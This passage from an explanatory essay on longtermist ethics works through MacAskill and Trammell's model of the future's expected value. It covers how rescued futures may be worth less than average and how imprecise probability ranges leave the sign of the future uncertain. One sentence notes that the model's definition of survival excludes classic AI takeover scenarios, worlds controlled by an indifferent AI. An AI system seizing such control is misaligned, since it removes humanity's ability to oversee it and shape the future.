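The first row describes a future that is sure to be better than extinction but falls far short of the best. In the last row, the future has a 90% chance of being slightly worse than extinction, and a small chance of a wonderful outcome provides all of the expected value. Someone who estimates 5–10% could believe either.

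The estimate also assumes part of what the optimist wants to prove. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out the model formally and assume that the value of the future, if we survive, is currently positive. They also count a future as "survival" only if nothing this century locks in a value very close to zero. This excludes most classic AI takeover scenarios, so the figure leaves out many of the worlds that an indifferent AI would control. "Value" here may also include knowledge, beauty or freedom as well as experience, so a civilisation could in principle score 7% with more suffering than pleasure.

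MacAskill and Trammell also show that a future saved from catastrophe can be worth much less than such an average suggests. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world would achieve 19% of the best feasible value if it survived, and a badly run one only 1%, so the average is 10%. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, and the expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell accept that, on some moral views, a rescued future could even be worse than extinction on average.

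### Whether any precise probability is justified

Some people think all these figures are too precise because they depend on things nobody can yet estimate, such as how fast fanaticism will spread or how often powerful agents will carry out threats. Forecasters cannot learn from past mistakes here, as they can with elections, because nobody has ever seen how a galactic civilisation turns out.

One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose someone can say only that the −100 future in the earlier gamble has a probability between 0.1% and 10%, with the probability of the zero outcome adjusted so that all the probabilities still sum to 100%. The expected total then lies between +4.35 and −5.55, so it could be positive or negative.

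Defenders of precise probabilities reply that we have to act anyway, so we might as well use our best guess. But the best guess isn't obvious even for this simple range, because two midpoints that both seem reasonable give expected totals with opposite signs. The ordinary midpoint of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which gives −0.6. If we think in multiples instead, the midpoint is 1% (ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the upper one), which gives +3.45.

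This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is very confident about the sign of the future as a whole, but a weaker reason to give up on estimates, because evidence can still change the judgements that set the ends of a range. If someone found out how to build capable digital workers that cannot suffer, the upper end of this range should fall. If it fell to 4%, the expected total would be at least +0.45, and its sign would be clear again.

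Some comparisons also hold across the whole range. If an action shifts one percentage point of probability from the −100 future to the zero outcome, the expected total rises by 1, whether the −100 future's original probability was 2% or 10%. People who disagree about whether the future is likely to be good can therefore agree that such an action would improve it.
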